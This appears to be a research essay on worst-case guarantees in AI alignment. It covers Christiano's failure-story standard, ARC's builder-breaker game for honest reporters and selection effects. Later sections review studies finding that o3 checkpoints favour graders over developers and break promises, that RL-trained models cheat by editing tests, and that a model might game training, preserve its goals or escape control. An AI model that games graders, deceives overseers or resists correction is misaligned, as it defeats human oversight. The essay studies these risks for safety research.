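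The theorems still assume limits on what Alice can do with her intelligence. She can answer questions and break them down, and a judge correctly decides whatever remains. A superhuman debater might instead find claims that people reliably misjudge, or a way out of the datacentre. Giving Bob more computing power doesn't prevent either. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, but that helps only if somebody can recognise those questions.

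## The standard of no plausible failure story

The debate theorems assume fixed conditions that a superhuman system might not meet. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) proposes a more open-ended standard. The goal is to find training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story about how they lead to egregious misalignment. Christiano uses this term for an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting their attempts to correct it. The guarantee would cover every case that someone can describe in detail without contradicting what we know about the world.

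Most ways of avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts about neural networks, such as what they tend to learn and how that changes as the networks grow. Christiano wants a method that works whatever those facts turn out to be. It must also be competitive, meaning it produces AI about as useful as the unsafe alternative at a similar cost. Otherwise, people would have a strong incentive to use the unsafe alternative.

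The standard covers egregious misalignment, not ordinary mistakes. Christiano compares egregious misalignment to a malicious file that, when unzipped, makes the computer record every keystroke and send the record to a stranger. Well-written software should never allow this, whatever the mathematics of compression turns out to be. One critic objected that egregious misalignment is not a strange failure, because optimising for almost anything produces it by default. Christiano agrees that it is the default in some sense if nobody takes countermeasures. But it is one of the few failures so clearly different from what people want that we can hope to avoid it even in the worst case.

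This standard is stricter than requiring a method to work in practice, but it may be easier to make progress towards. One story is enough to reject a method, and thinking of a story is usually quicker than running experiments. Researchers can also use simple, extreme examples without having to predict what future AI will look like. ARC also cares about the worst case because a method that works for human-level AI may fail soon after AI passes that level, before anyone has time to develop another.

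### Methods and failure stories

Christiano's research alternates between two activities, proposing methods and telling stories about how they fail:

1. Propose a training method.
2. Tell a story in which it produces an AI that is egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.
3. Add detail to the story to find out whether it contradicts itself or anything known about the world.
4. If the story survives, change the method or look for a new one.
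5. If no new method comes to mind, go back to the surviving stories. It may be reasonable to rule some of them out with an explicit assumption about the world.

If no one can think of a plausible failure story for a method, the next step is to make the method more precise, because flaws are easier to find in precise methods. If the method is fully precise and there is still no failure story, it is ready to be built.

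Christiano's example of an explicit assumption is strategy-stealing, which holds roughly that people with aligned AI and similar resources could use an equivalent of any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence. This rules out stories in which unaligned AI wins just because its strategies are unavailable to everyone else. The assumption is open to doubt, since people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, but critics can argue about it because it is explicit.

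If every method fails, Christiano tries to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as a success. A commenter called Ofer suggested such an account for methods that use AI helpers to supervise other AIs. Perhaps no model is both capable enough to be a useful helper and weak enough to trust without further helpers. Ofer compared this to evolution, where the first mammal was too weak to be dangerous and humans might be clever enough to help, but nothing in between seems to have been both safe and clever enough to help.

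### Judging whether a story is plausible

Christiano illustrates the process with three methods. The first trains an AI on human judgments of predicted videos and fails in the same way as SmartVault. The second adds AI assistants that point out consequences people have missed. It fails if the AI found its model of the world through a search too long for any assistant to retrace. People then have to use that model to stay competitive, but they can't check what it predicts about events off camera.

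The third method, imitative generalization, searches only among models of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help. It looks for one that people find plausible and can use to predict the data. In Christiano's failure story, the AI learns a model that describes the world in terms of atoms and predicts everything else by simulating them. The training videos are stored on a computer, so one can read them off the simulated atoms of that computer.

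Suppose a description of the atoms lowers a model's plausibility by 1,000 bits and predicts the videos perfectly. An explanation of which atoms make up a diamond lowers it by another 100 bits and doesn't improve the predictions, so the search leaves the explanation out. People end up with a model that predicts every video but doesn't help them find out whether the diamond is safe.

Christiano found this story inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. This brought him only "a temporary sigh of relief", because a more modest story ends the same way. The AI can reason about some things in a rough, high-level way and still use a model that is lower-level than human concepts, or alien to them. The explanation of diamonds still lowers plausibility without improving the predictions. Christiano concluded that this could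 probably happen, so the method needed repair.

A failure story is plausible if there is some plausible way to fill in all its details. The story doesn't have to be likely, and the networks in it don't have to be realistic. Many people object to the lack of realism, since no real network reasons purely by simulating atoms. Christiano replies that powerful models will probably do some things of this kind, and that a method that fails for simple reasoning is unlikely to work for complicated reasoning. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have a given desirable property in some part, but less likely to have it in every part.

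The standard excludes some failure stories. Christiano rejects those that work only because the model is too weak to understand roughly what people want. ARC's 2021 report also excludes a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana", because Christiano and colleagues think realistic training would prevent it. A banana reporter fits all the data from before 2022, and the no-free-lunch theorems supply counterexamples of this kind against every method, so no method could meet the standard if such stories counted.

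But the banana reporter closely resembles Hilton's example of a model that behaves normally until 2032, which ARC takes seriously. Presumably the difference is that a scheming model would have a reason to wait. That is a judgment about what training tends to produce, so the standard depends partly on facts about neural networks.

### One round of the builder-breaker game

The 2021 report applies the builder-breaker game to SmartVault, where the builder has to find a way to train an honest reporter. In one round, the builder proposes that a trusted person operate SmartVault and try to fool other people who are watching. The operator then labels what really happened, so the labels should be correct even when the observers are wrong.

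The breaker has to supply a test case, here one in which the AI and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Real networks are messier, but the case is consistent and physically possible. Under the rules, the builder's strategy therefore must not fail in it, "regardless of how likely that is".

The builder explains why the new labels should help. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9 to tamper with the camera. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the same wrong answer, so training penalises it. An honest reporter gets the answer right as long as the AI itself has noticed the tampering.

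The breaker replies with a different dishonest reporter that still uses only human knowledge, but much more thoroughly. It checks for all the weaknesses a person might have thought of, including number 9. It makes mistakes in training only when the AI has also missed the tampering, and then the honest reporter makes the same mistakes. But if the AI later finds an attack that depends on some fact about transistors that no human knows, only the honest reporter would report it.

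At this point the builder can challenge the story, ask for more detail or argue that training would find the honest reporter. If the challenge succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case. Here the breaker wins, so the builder needs a new strategy.

The builder's next idea is to have AI assistants teach people the missing science. The breaker answers that training an AI to make discoveries may take fewer resources than working out the science that explains them. A future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less compute to train than a system that can explain why each protein folds as it does. The assistants then could not teach people everything the AI has learned without making the method uncompetitive.

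A builder could win this exchange by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that training can, but nobody knows how to show that. It is also unclear how to catch a breaker in a contradiction if the breaker answers "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn some fact in a particular way. The burden of proof is therefore on the builder.

Later strategies penalise reporters for how they compute their answers. For example, the builder penalises reporters that use the later stages of the AI's computation. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the AI has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, but a dishonest reporter that simulates people has to wait until the AI has also worked out what the camera will show. The breaker replies with a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and steals the diamond only if nobody could ever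 notice. Rigging the camera settles what people will believe before the diamond's fate is settled, so the dishonest reporter can answer first.

The breaker must also show that the AI understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer and knew it was wrong. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly theft, but the report leaves aside less clear cases, such as replacing its atoms one at a time over many years. The players often skip details, as mathematicians do in informal proofs, but they should be able to supply them on request. If someone can't make a counterexample precise when asked, that is a reason to distrust it.

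In early 2022 ARC opened the game to the public. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a strategy to handle every counterexample already listed, so the breaker would need a new one to defeat it. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. ARC grouped about 90% of the submissions by the counterexamples that defeated them.

One prize-winning idea was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a robber tries repeatedly to put a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, and gets a little faster each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't catch it. The tenth attempt is almost the same as the ninth, but a reporter that simulates people switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was an AI that stores its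 knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence is a tiny change in the AI's internal state but a large change in what it represents, so the penalty would fall on honest reporters too.

### The chance of success and the example of cryptography

In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He based his optimism largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One is that people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out clearly why they can't. He also felt he had made a lot of progress over the previous ten years. In ARC's report, he gave about a 50% chance that the problem of training an honest reporter has a solution that works in the worst case. ARC's later work on estimating behaviour from weights is one attempt to turn the search into more precise mathematical problems.

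Even success wouldn't prove that the method is safe. At best, Christiano expected to have persuasive arguments and several years in which people had looked for a plausible failure story and not found one. Experiments could still turn up surprises, and developers would have to measure things like the method's extra cost. He thought there would eventually be far more practical work than theoretical work.

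Christiano cites early cryptography as a precedent for such an informal standard. Researchers began with stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and these gradually led to formal definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an eavesdropper with limited computing power learns nothing useful from an encrypted message. Researchers who study interactive proofs likewise worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" before they could define it. Christiano hopes the vague problem in alignment also has a precise one behind it. He admits that the cases differ, because a theorist can specify every point and line of a difficult graph but nobody can specify every detail of a story about the world.

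Wei Dai, who has written about both cryptography and alignment, asked why this comparison didn't make Christiano more pessimistic, since systems with security proofs have often turned out to be insecure. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on such systems in advance, and that the proofs were never meant to cover all of them. He said he would become more pessimistic if he saw analyses that had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. The weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 may turn out to be examples.

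### How strict the standard is

Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, asked how Christiano's standard compares with others and arranged five of them from weakest to strongest:

1. Naive alignment: someone can explain how the method is supposed to work.
2. Typical-case alignment: people have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. Worst-case alignment: people have tried hard and can't think of any plausible way it could fail.
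4. Ordinary paranoia: they can't think of any logically and physically possible way it could fail.
5. Security mindset: they also have an argument that it won't fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The names of the last two come from *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, an ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that someone will steal a file of passwords, so she encrypts the file and hides the key. A programmer with security mindset stores only a one-way scrambled version of each password, which is enough to check a login but can't be turned back into the password. The system no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file. The general aim is to explain briefly why the system is safe, using as few assumptions as possible.

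Kokotajlo placed Christiano at the third standard but asked what "plausible" means. The standard becomes ordinary paranoia if almost any story counts, and typical-case alignment if only realistic ones do. Christiano answered that he doesn't see the third and fourth standards as very different, and that the most plausible remaining story should become less plausible over time until it is obviously absurd. He regards the fifth as a more distant stopping point and expects experiments to replace much of the theory on the way there.

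That is a sensible way to do research, but it makes the standard hard to use as a guarantee, because two people can say that a method has no plausible failure story and mean quite different things. Even ARC's practice varies. Its rule about test cases is almost word for word Kokotajlo's fourth standard, while its exclusion of the banana reporter is closer to the third.

Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is strong enough to justify abandoning a method. People had objected early on that iterated amplification, one of Christiano's earlier proposals, would struggle to translate between two languages if its human supervisors knew only one of them. Shah thought the later story about events off camera was mostly a clearer version of the same objection, and asked what had changed. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until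 someone shows that it isn't. He didn't think amplification had ever been free of failure stories. The change was more in his view of what a solution would look like.

Shah then pointed out that one failure story seems to apply to every proposal. The designers fail to consider some situation, the AI learns a rule that works in all the situations they did consider, and the rule leads to disaster in the new one. This is close to a no-free-lunch argument told as a story. Christiano answers that the story is incomplete. He wants to know which rule the AI learned and why it would lead the AI to kill people. He then tries to refute the story, for instance by showing that some other model would do better in training or be easier to learn. He can't specify a billion parameters one at a time, so he accepts the story as plausible after adding a limited amount of detail.

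This demand for detail makes the standard possible to meet, but deciding how much detail is enough takes judgment. Shah liked the method but didn't think he could apply it himself. That is a serious problem for a guarantee, because other people need to be able to check it.

### Speculative dangers and probabilities

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) adapts the game to probabilities. The builder must argue from few assumptions, all explicit and as plausible as possible, to a meaningful conclusion about safety. The builder need only show that a catastrophe is unlikely. If the breaker then describes an unlikely failure, the builder can add an assumption that rules it out, and the players ask how probable that assumption is.

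For example, a builder might assume that at least one of several coins will land heads. The breaker objects that they might all land tails. With ten coins, this happens about once in a thousand tries, which may be too often. With a billion coins, the players can ignore it. Demski adds that one unlikely counterexample may be a sign of many more. If there are 200 independent ways to fail and each has a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one failure is about 18%.

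Demski also suggests counting how many assumptions could fail without ruining the case for safety. If three arguments each rely on a different pair of three assumptions, any one assumption can be false and one argument will still stand. He warns that people can easily inflate this count by accepting weak arguments.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, complained that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are working in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Suppose developers reward an AI for approaching diamonds. The breaker says the AI might learn to care about the reward process rather than diamonds, and everyone concludes that ordinary reinforcement learning won't work. Turner would rather find out which training conditions lead to which result. Perhaps the AI already has a concept of diamonds but no detailed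 concept of its own training, so the first rewards strengthen an interest in diamonds.

Demski replied that this is a legitimate move for the builder, who can also test the assumption. Turner accepted this and said that he was criticising the game as people usually play it. They still disagreed about how much such tests show. Demski thinks that a large enough network may contain both motives from the start, so training has to favour the right one, and he doubts that experiments on today's systems carry over to much more capable ones. Turner thinks this argument proves too much, because one could make it against any training objective.

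Turner's complaint applies more strongly to Christiano's version, in which even a very unlikely failure can rule out a method. Researchers may therefore reject a method that would almost certainly have worked. Demski's version avoids this, but it requires estimating how probable each failure is, and for future AI those estimates depend on the facts that Christiano wanted to avoid relying on.

### Failures nobody has thought of

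A commenter on Christiano's post noticed that he was looking for a method whose failures people can't think of, not one that has no failures. A guarantee requires the second. The MIRI dialogue explains why the difference matters when something is searching for weaknesses. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not find one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program might still find one, perhaps in places that, in the dialogue's words, "you yourself failed to imagine". A superhuman AI that searches for plans could do the same.

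Christiano replied that the distinction becomes important only once there is a method that nobody can tell a failure story about, which seemed a long way off. People would then try to explain why no such story can exist. This is the right next step, but it is also Kokotajlo's fifth standard. The explanation would need its own premises, perhaps about what training produces or what an adversary can compute, and the guarantee would depend on them. The years of failed attempts to find a failure story would only be evidence for those premises.

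The objection is weaker than it looks in one respect, because nobody has to imagine the actual attack. The breaker in ARC's game never explained how to exploit the transistors, and only had to say that the AI might know some physics that people don't. A method that survived this story would be safe against many attacks that nobody has thought of. So the standard is limited by which kinds of failure people can imagine, and there are far fewer kinds of failure than attacks.

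People also miss whole kinds of failure. Experiments with debate revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments after years of theoretical work on debate and amplification. Christiano wrote afterwards that the problem should have been obvious in advance, but that there were too many possible flaws to give each one the attention it deserved. ARC had already considered most of the approaches submitted to the public contest, which suggests that its own search had been fairly thorough. But several submissions contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, and people found them within about two months. Anyone who claims that a method has no plausible failure story should therefore publish which kinds of failure they considered and who looked for others, so that outsiders can judge how much weight the claim deserves.

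## Does anything search for the cases an assumption leaves out?

Each of these guarantees leaves out some cases, usually because they seem improbable or would need an implausibly capable opponent. Leaving out a rare bad case is a small risk if cases arise at random, but its rarity gives little protection if something selects for it.

Suppose one candidate in a million is faulty, where the candidates might be networks, plans or inputs. A random draw picks a faulty one once in a million times. A search over a billion candidates meets about a thousand faulty ones, but if they score no better than the others, the winner is still faulty only once in a million times. If instead the scores follow a bell curve and the fault raises a candidate's score by a fixed amount, a search that returns the highest-scoring of the billion is more likely to pick a faulty candidate than a random draw is.

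| Advantage of a faulty candidate | Chance that the winner is faulty |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% |
| 1 standard deviation | about 0.03% |
| 2 standard deviations | about 3% |
| 3 standard deviations | about 64% |

The size of the search also matters. If about one candidate in a million is faulty, a search of a thousand has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a faulty one, so a small search is fairly safe even if the fault gives a candidate a great advantage.

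### Gradient descent and the AI it produces

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research separates two arguments that alignment researchers often confuse. The first is that a misaligned AI optimises against the people overseeing it. If ten clever people check its proposed actions for hidden dangers, it will probably find a dangerous action that all ten miss, even though such actions are a tiny fraction of all possible actions. Blocking some of the strategies that could get the AI through training also achieves little, since it can use one of the others.

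Shlegeris's second argument concerns gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Gradient descent doesn't search for harmful networks, and a network can do harm only if training produces it, so the risk depends on how common dangerous networks are. If most of the networks gradient descent can find are misaligned, it may well produce a misaligned one, but if half were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of getting an aligned one.

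The two worries call for different replies when someone says that a failure is far-fetched. If the worry is that an AI is optimising against people, we can agree that the harmful action would be very unusual and still expect it, because a powerful process is selecting for actions like it. The sceptic then has to show that nothing selects for such actions, that none exist, or that they are too hard for the AI to find. If the worry is about gradient descent, we have to deny that the failure is far-fetched and argue about what the distribution of networks looks like.

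Shlegeris adds that people who assume the worst to get a more general solution, as cryptographers do, can concede that a case is unlikely and work on it anyway. Christiano's search for failure stories relies largely on this argument. It is a good reason to study an unlikely case, but not a reason to think a guarantee that excludes the case is unsafe.

Gradient descent favours networks with low loss, so it is not quite a random draw. SmartVault's human simulator has lower loss than the honest reporter whenever the judges make mistakes, so training could favour it even though nothing in the process is hostile. The 50% in Shlegeris's example therefore has to be a share of the networks that training tends to find, which could be very different from the share among all networks that fit the data.

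### The model and "the parameters of nature"

For a related reason, ARC trusts samples of a model's inputs but not of its behaviour. Winer writes that gradient descent has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised "the parameters of nature" in this way.

Suppose the inputs are numbers from a bell curve with a known width but an unknown centre. One can estimate the centre from samples and then calculate the model's average behaviour over the whole curve, including parts that no sample reached. An input more than six standard deviations above the centre has a probability of about one in a billion, so even a disastrous response to it barely changes the estimated risk. This estimate is reasonable if the inputs arise naturally, but a program designed to exploit the flaw could send such an input every time.

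Winer makes one exception, for data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the data. This exception matters more when other models write much of what a model reads. AI agents work with code, messages and web pages that may come from other agents, including copies of themselves. Most of this text is probably harmless, since a task like summarising a meeting doesn't involve searching for inputs that make the reader misbehave. But the writer's weights were produced by the same kind of optimisation as the reader's, so Winer's reason for trusting samples no longer applies to what the writer produces. If the writer behaves normally until 2032, a sample of its earlier messages won't show what it will send afterwards.

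A developer could analyse both models as one system, so that only inputs from outside the system count as nature. That seems a natural extension of ARC's approach, but it requires both models' weights, and a developer has no access to a competitor's. Winer's contrast still holds for the question of how many users want help with homework. For agents that mostly read other agents' output, a guarantee needs either this joint analysis or an adversarial assumption about the inputs.

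### Traits that spread without being rewarded

The contrast also depends on what training selects for. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for a process that changes the share of each strategy in proportion to the reward it earns, the equation is

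change in the average trait = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward,

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if strategies with more of the trait tend to earn more. The trait need not cause the reward.

Suppose one attempt in a million uses a strategy that earns an average reward of 0.6, while all other attempts earn 0.5. Each round multiplies the odds of the strategy by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so after 76 rounds about half of all attempts use it. In the bound of Bengio and colleagues, C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share of dangerous networks. A similar rise in that share would make C about 500,000, so their starting share of one in a million would give a bound of 50%. They try to keep C small by never rewarding predictions for their effects on the world, but ordinary RL has no such restriction.

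*Trait Hitchhiking* includes a small experiment of this kind. A simple policy chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts, and a standard RL algorithm trained it on a reward that depended on a hidden quality of each action. The experimenters gave the actions a trait that correlated with this quality but was not part of the reward. During training, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

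*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about what RL will do with testable quantities, and van der Weij and colleagues checked it on several RL set-ups and models. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards.

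Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. If 10,000 training steps all use one environment, a habit that works only there gets as much reinforcement as a general strategy. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit is reinforced for 100 steps and the general strategy for all 10,000. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate after training however improbable it was at the start. On logarithmic scales, the variety needed rises roughly in a straight line as that initial probability falls, so making reward-seeking a thousand times rarer multiplies the variety needed by a roughly fixed factor. Rarity therefore gives some protection, but developers can erode it by training on more kinds of task, which they have commercial reasons to do.

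### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Whether real models seek reward is hard to observe, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do as its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe:

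1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and the developers prefer the opposite.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model under study on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare their behaviour. The more closely it follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model.

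They didn't state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted. They also had to describe two authorities at once, because when the documents mentioned only one, models tended to infer that the others agreed with it.

Højmark and colleagues studied four checkpoints, or saved stages, from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They first tested conflicts over coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices between those other authorities changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The trend toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain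 on others.

They then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and must later break the promise to complete its work. With about 300 runs in each condition, the copies broke the promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
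| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise almost 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the first kind of document hardly changed that rate. The 9% is more striking because the model became honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

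Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The one based on gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

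These results are a problem for a guarantee that depends on a prior. A record of good behaviour under grading is about equally likely whether a model is honest or reward-seeking, so it barely changes the ratio of their probabilities from the prior. A prior that makes reward-seeking improbable because few possible networks work that way doesn't account for how this network was produced. A guardrail that keeps every plausible theory, like the one Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024, can still account for the possibility of reward-seeking if the prior gives it enough weight.

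A guarantee about a training process bounds the right quantity, since δ is the chance that training itself produces the fault. But the early and late checkpoints came from the same run and behaved very differently, so a bound for one doesn't apply to the other.

Reward-seeking models weaken adversarial guarantees the least, because the debate theorems assume that the debaters play to win, and a reward-seeking model fits that assumption fairly well. After the debate, however, the model acts with no judge present. As Højmark and colleagues point out, nothing then ties its behaviour to what the developers intended.

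### Models that game their training

Paul Christiano worried in 2026 that training might converge on models that game it by pursuing whatever behaviour it is most likely to reinforce. When developers penalise bad behaviour, such a model may learn to avoid the penalty while still seeking reward. A sufficiently powerful model might then escape human control so that it could cheat without being penalised.

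A model with ambitious long-term goals would be worse, even though it might look better in evaluations. If it wants people to deploy it widely and knows that they are evaluating it, it will behave well in every evaluation. If training drifted towards such a model by accident, the good scores would reinforce the change, and further training might only make the model smarter. Researchers who keep adjusting their methods until something seems to work are also running a search, as gradient descent does, and could select such a model without knowing it. Christiano treats none of this as settled, and says it isn't clear that more of today's training would make models seek reward robustly.

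Højmark and colleagues note that a model may also seek the grader's approval to protect some other objective, for example to keep training from modifying it. Such a model might consider how its actions during training will shape its later versions. Even if it did this to protect goals its developers wanted, the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

Such reasoning would weaken Shlegeris's distinction, because in RL the model generates the attempts that the grader scores, and the model might have an aim even though gradient descent has none. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that the model's exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward evaluates. A model that deliberately avoids an action prevents training from reinforcing it.

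The theory behind a training-process guarantee therefore has to predict the model's choices during training, and an adversarial guarantee has to account for an opponent that may already be active before deployment. The debate safety case assumes that debaters don't withhold good strategies to keep training from reinforcing those strategies, and a model that protects its goals from training could violate that assumption. A prior over worlds doesn't cover this behavior unless some of its hypotheses describe the learner's own training.

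### Reasons to doubt that training converges on gaming

The o3 results come from a single RL run, without the safety training a released model would get, and mostly from short coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in an attempt to replicate the results on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL.

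This negative result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get reliable results from their documents, and they warn that a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model might only mean that the documents didn't work. Olmo's training may also have been too limited or too uniform to favour reward-seeking, but that is a guess. The replication is at least a good reason not to treat the o3 trend as a law of RL.

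The argument from variety also supports doing what the developers intend, since that too is a general strategy and earns reward in every environment where the grader is accurate. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader and the developers disagree, so better graders would bring the situation closer to the first row of the table of a billion candidates, where the fault confers no advantage. Even with better graders, training still could not penalise a reward-seeker that is never caught.

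RL can spread good traits as well. OpenAI used it to train a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction, in fields including health, law and engineering. The model outperformed one trained with the same amount of compute on most of the benchmarks outside the training data, of which there were more than 50. This counts against the idea that RL inevitably makes models worse. It is weaker evidence about their motives, since a model that guessed what the benchmarks rewarded would also score higher.

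The best hope for a guarantee based on rarity is that RL can reinforce only what the model already does sometimes. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how RL favours behaviours that are already more common, so a model's initial tendencies strongly affect where it ends up. If a model hardly ever thinks about its grader when RL begins, other ways of earning reward may become established first. To rely on this, developers would have to keep such reasoning rare from the start. Højmark and colleagues examined two o3 checkpoints on tasks designed to elicit reasoning about graders, and found it explicitly in 30–32% of transcripts. That is far too often for a guarantee about similar models to treat such reasoning as rare.

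## Can the assumption be tested before anyone relies on it?

The o3 transcripts showed that it was wrong to assume models rarely reason about graders, before anyone had relied on a guarantee based on that assumption. An assumption is worth more if its failure would be discovered this early. If a plant depends on a safety valve that nobody has ever opened, the first sign that the valve doesn't work would be the destruction of the plant.

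### What a clean record shows

The simplest test is to run a system many times and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ. This falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, which is about 3, so after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand such runs support a rate below 0.3%, and supporting a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion.

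A limit of one catastrophe per billion uses is not too strict, because a system used ten billion times would still cause about ten. To be 95% confident of fewer than one expected failure over a whole deployment, developers would need about three times as many test runs as there will be uses.

All the runs must also come from the distribution the system will meet in use. A model that behaves well only until 2032 could pass three billion tests in 2026. According to *Returning to ARC*, today's AI systems are fully aware that they are being evaluated, so even realistic prompts may not show how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

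### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Cleverer methods need far fewer runs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares four of them on small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as English words, Spanish words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model on about four billion inputs of each kind. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

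Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an input that triggers the event appears one time in a million in normal use, but the sampler produces it one time in ten. Each appearance then counts as only 0.00001 of an event. If the input appears 100 times in 1,000 draws, the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million.

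The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. The better one splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real runs into about four billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

The two importance-sampling methods did best, followed by the splitting method. The fourth method, which fits a bell curve, was barely better than guessing the same number every time. These results are encouraging for testing, but importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, and sometimes nobody can. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that uses the standard SHA-256 hash function to turn its input into a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, yet we can easily estimate the probability of that code by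 treating the outputs as random. A dangerous model could hide its trigger behind such a code, which is one reason ARC still wants methods that examine the model's internals.

Hilton has suggested a way to make the search easier. An intelligent model may detect inconsistencies in fake news articles that testers write from 2032. But testers could randomise the president's name and everything else they are unsure of, so that a small fraction of the articles would be convincing. They would then only need to estimate how often the model misbehaves on the whole collection, without having to find a convincing article themselves. This works only if the estimator can detect a very small probability.

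A follow-up suggests that the estimators were less ready for use than the first results implied. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs because it never finds a trigger. Wu and Hilton used a scoring formula that doesn't work for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody testing a real system would have.

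Parulekar and Liu propose a score that also works for estimates of zero and lets users decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also built an estimator that approaches the event in stages, since a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine successive steps that each have a probability of one in ten. With roughly equal penalties for the two errors, their estimator beat the splitting method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the splitting method could do better because it tends to overestimate. I would accept that bias in a safety test, where the worst possible answer is zero for something that does happen.

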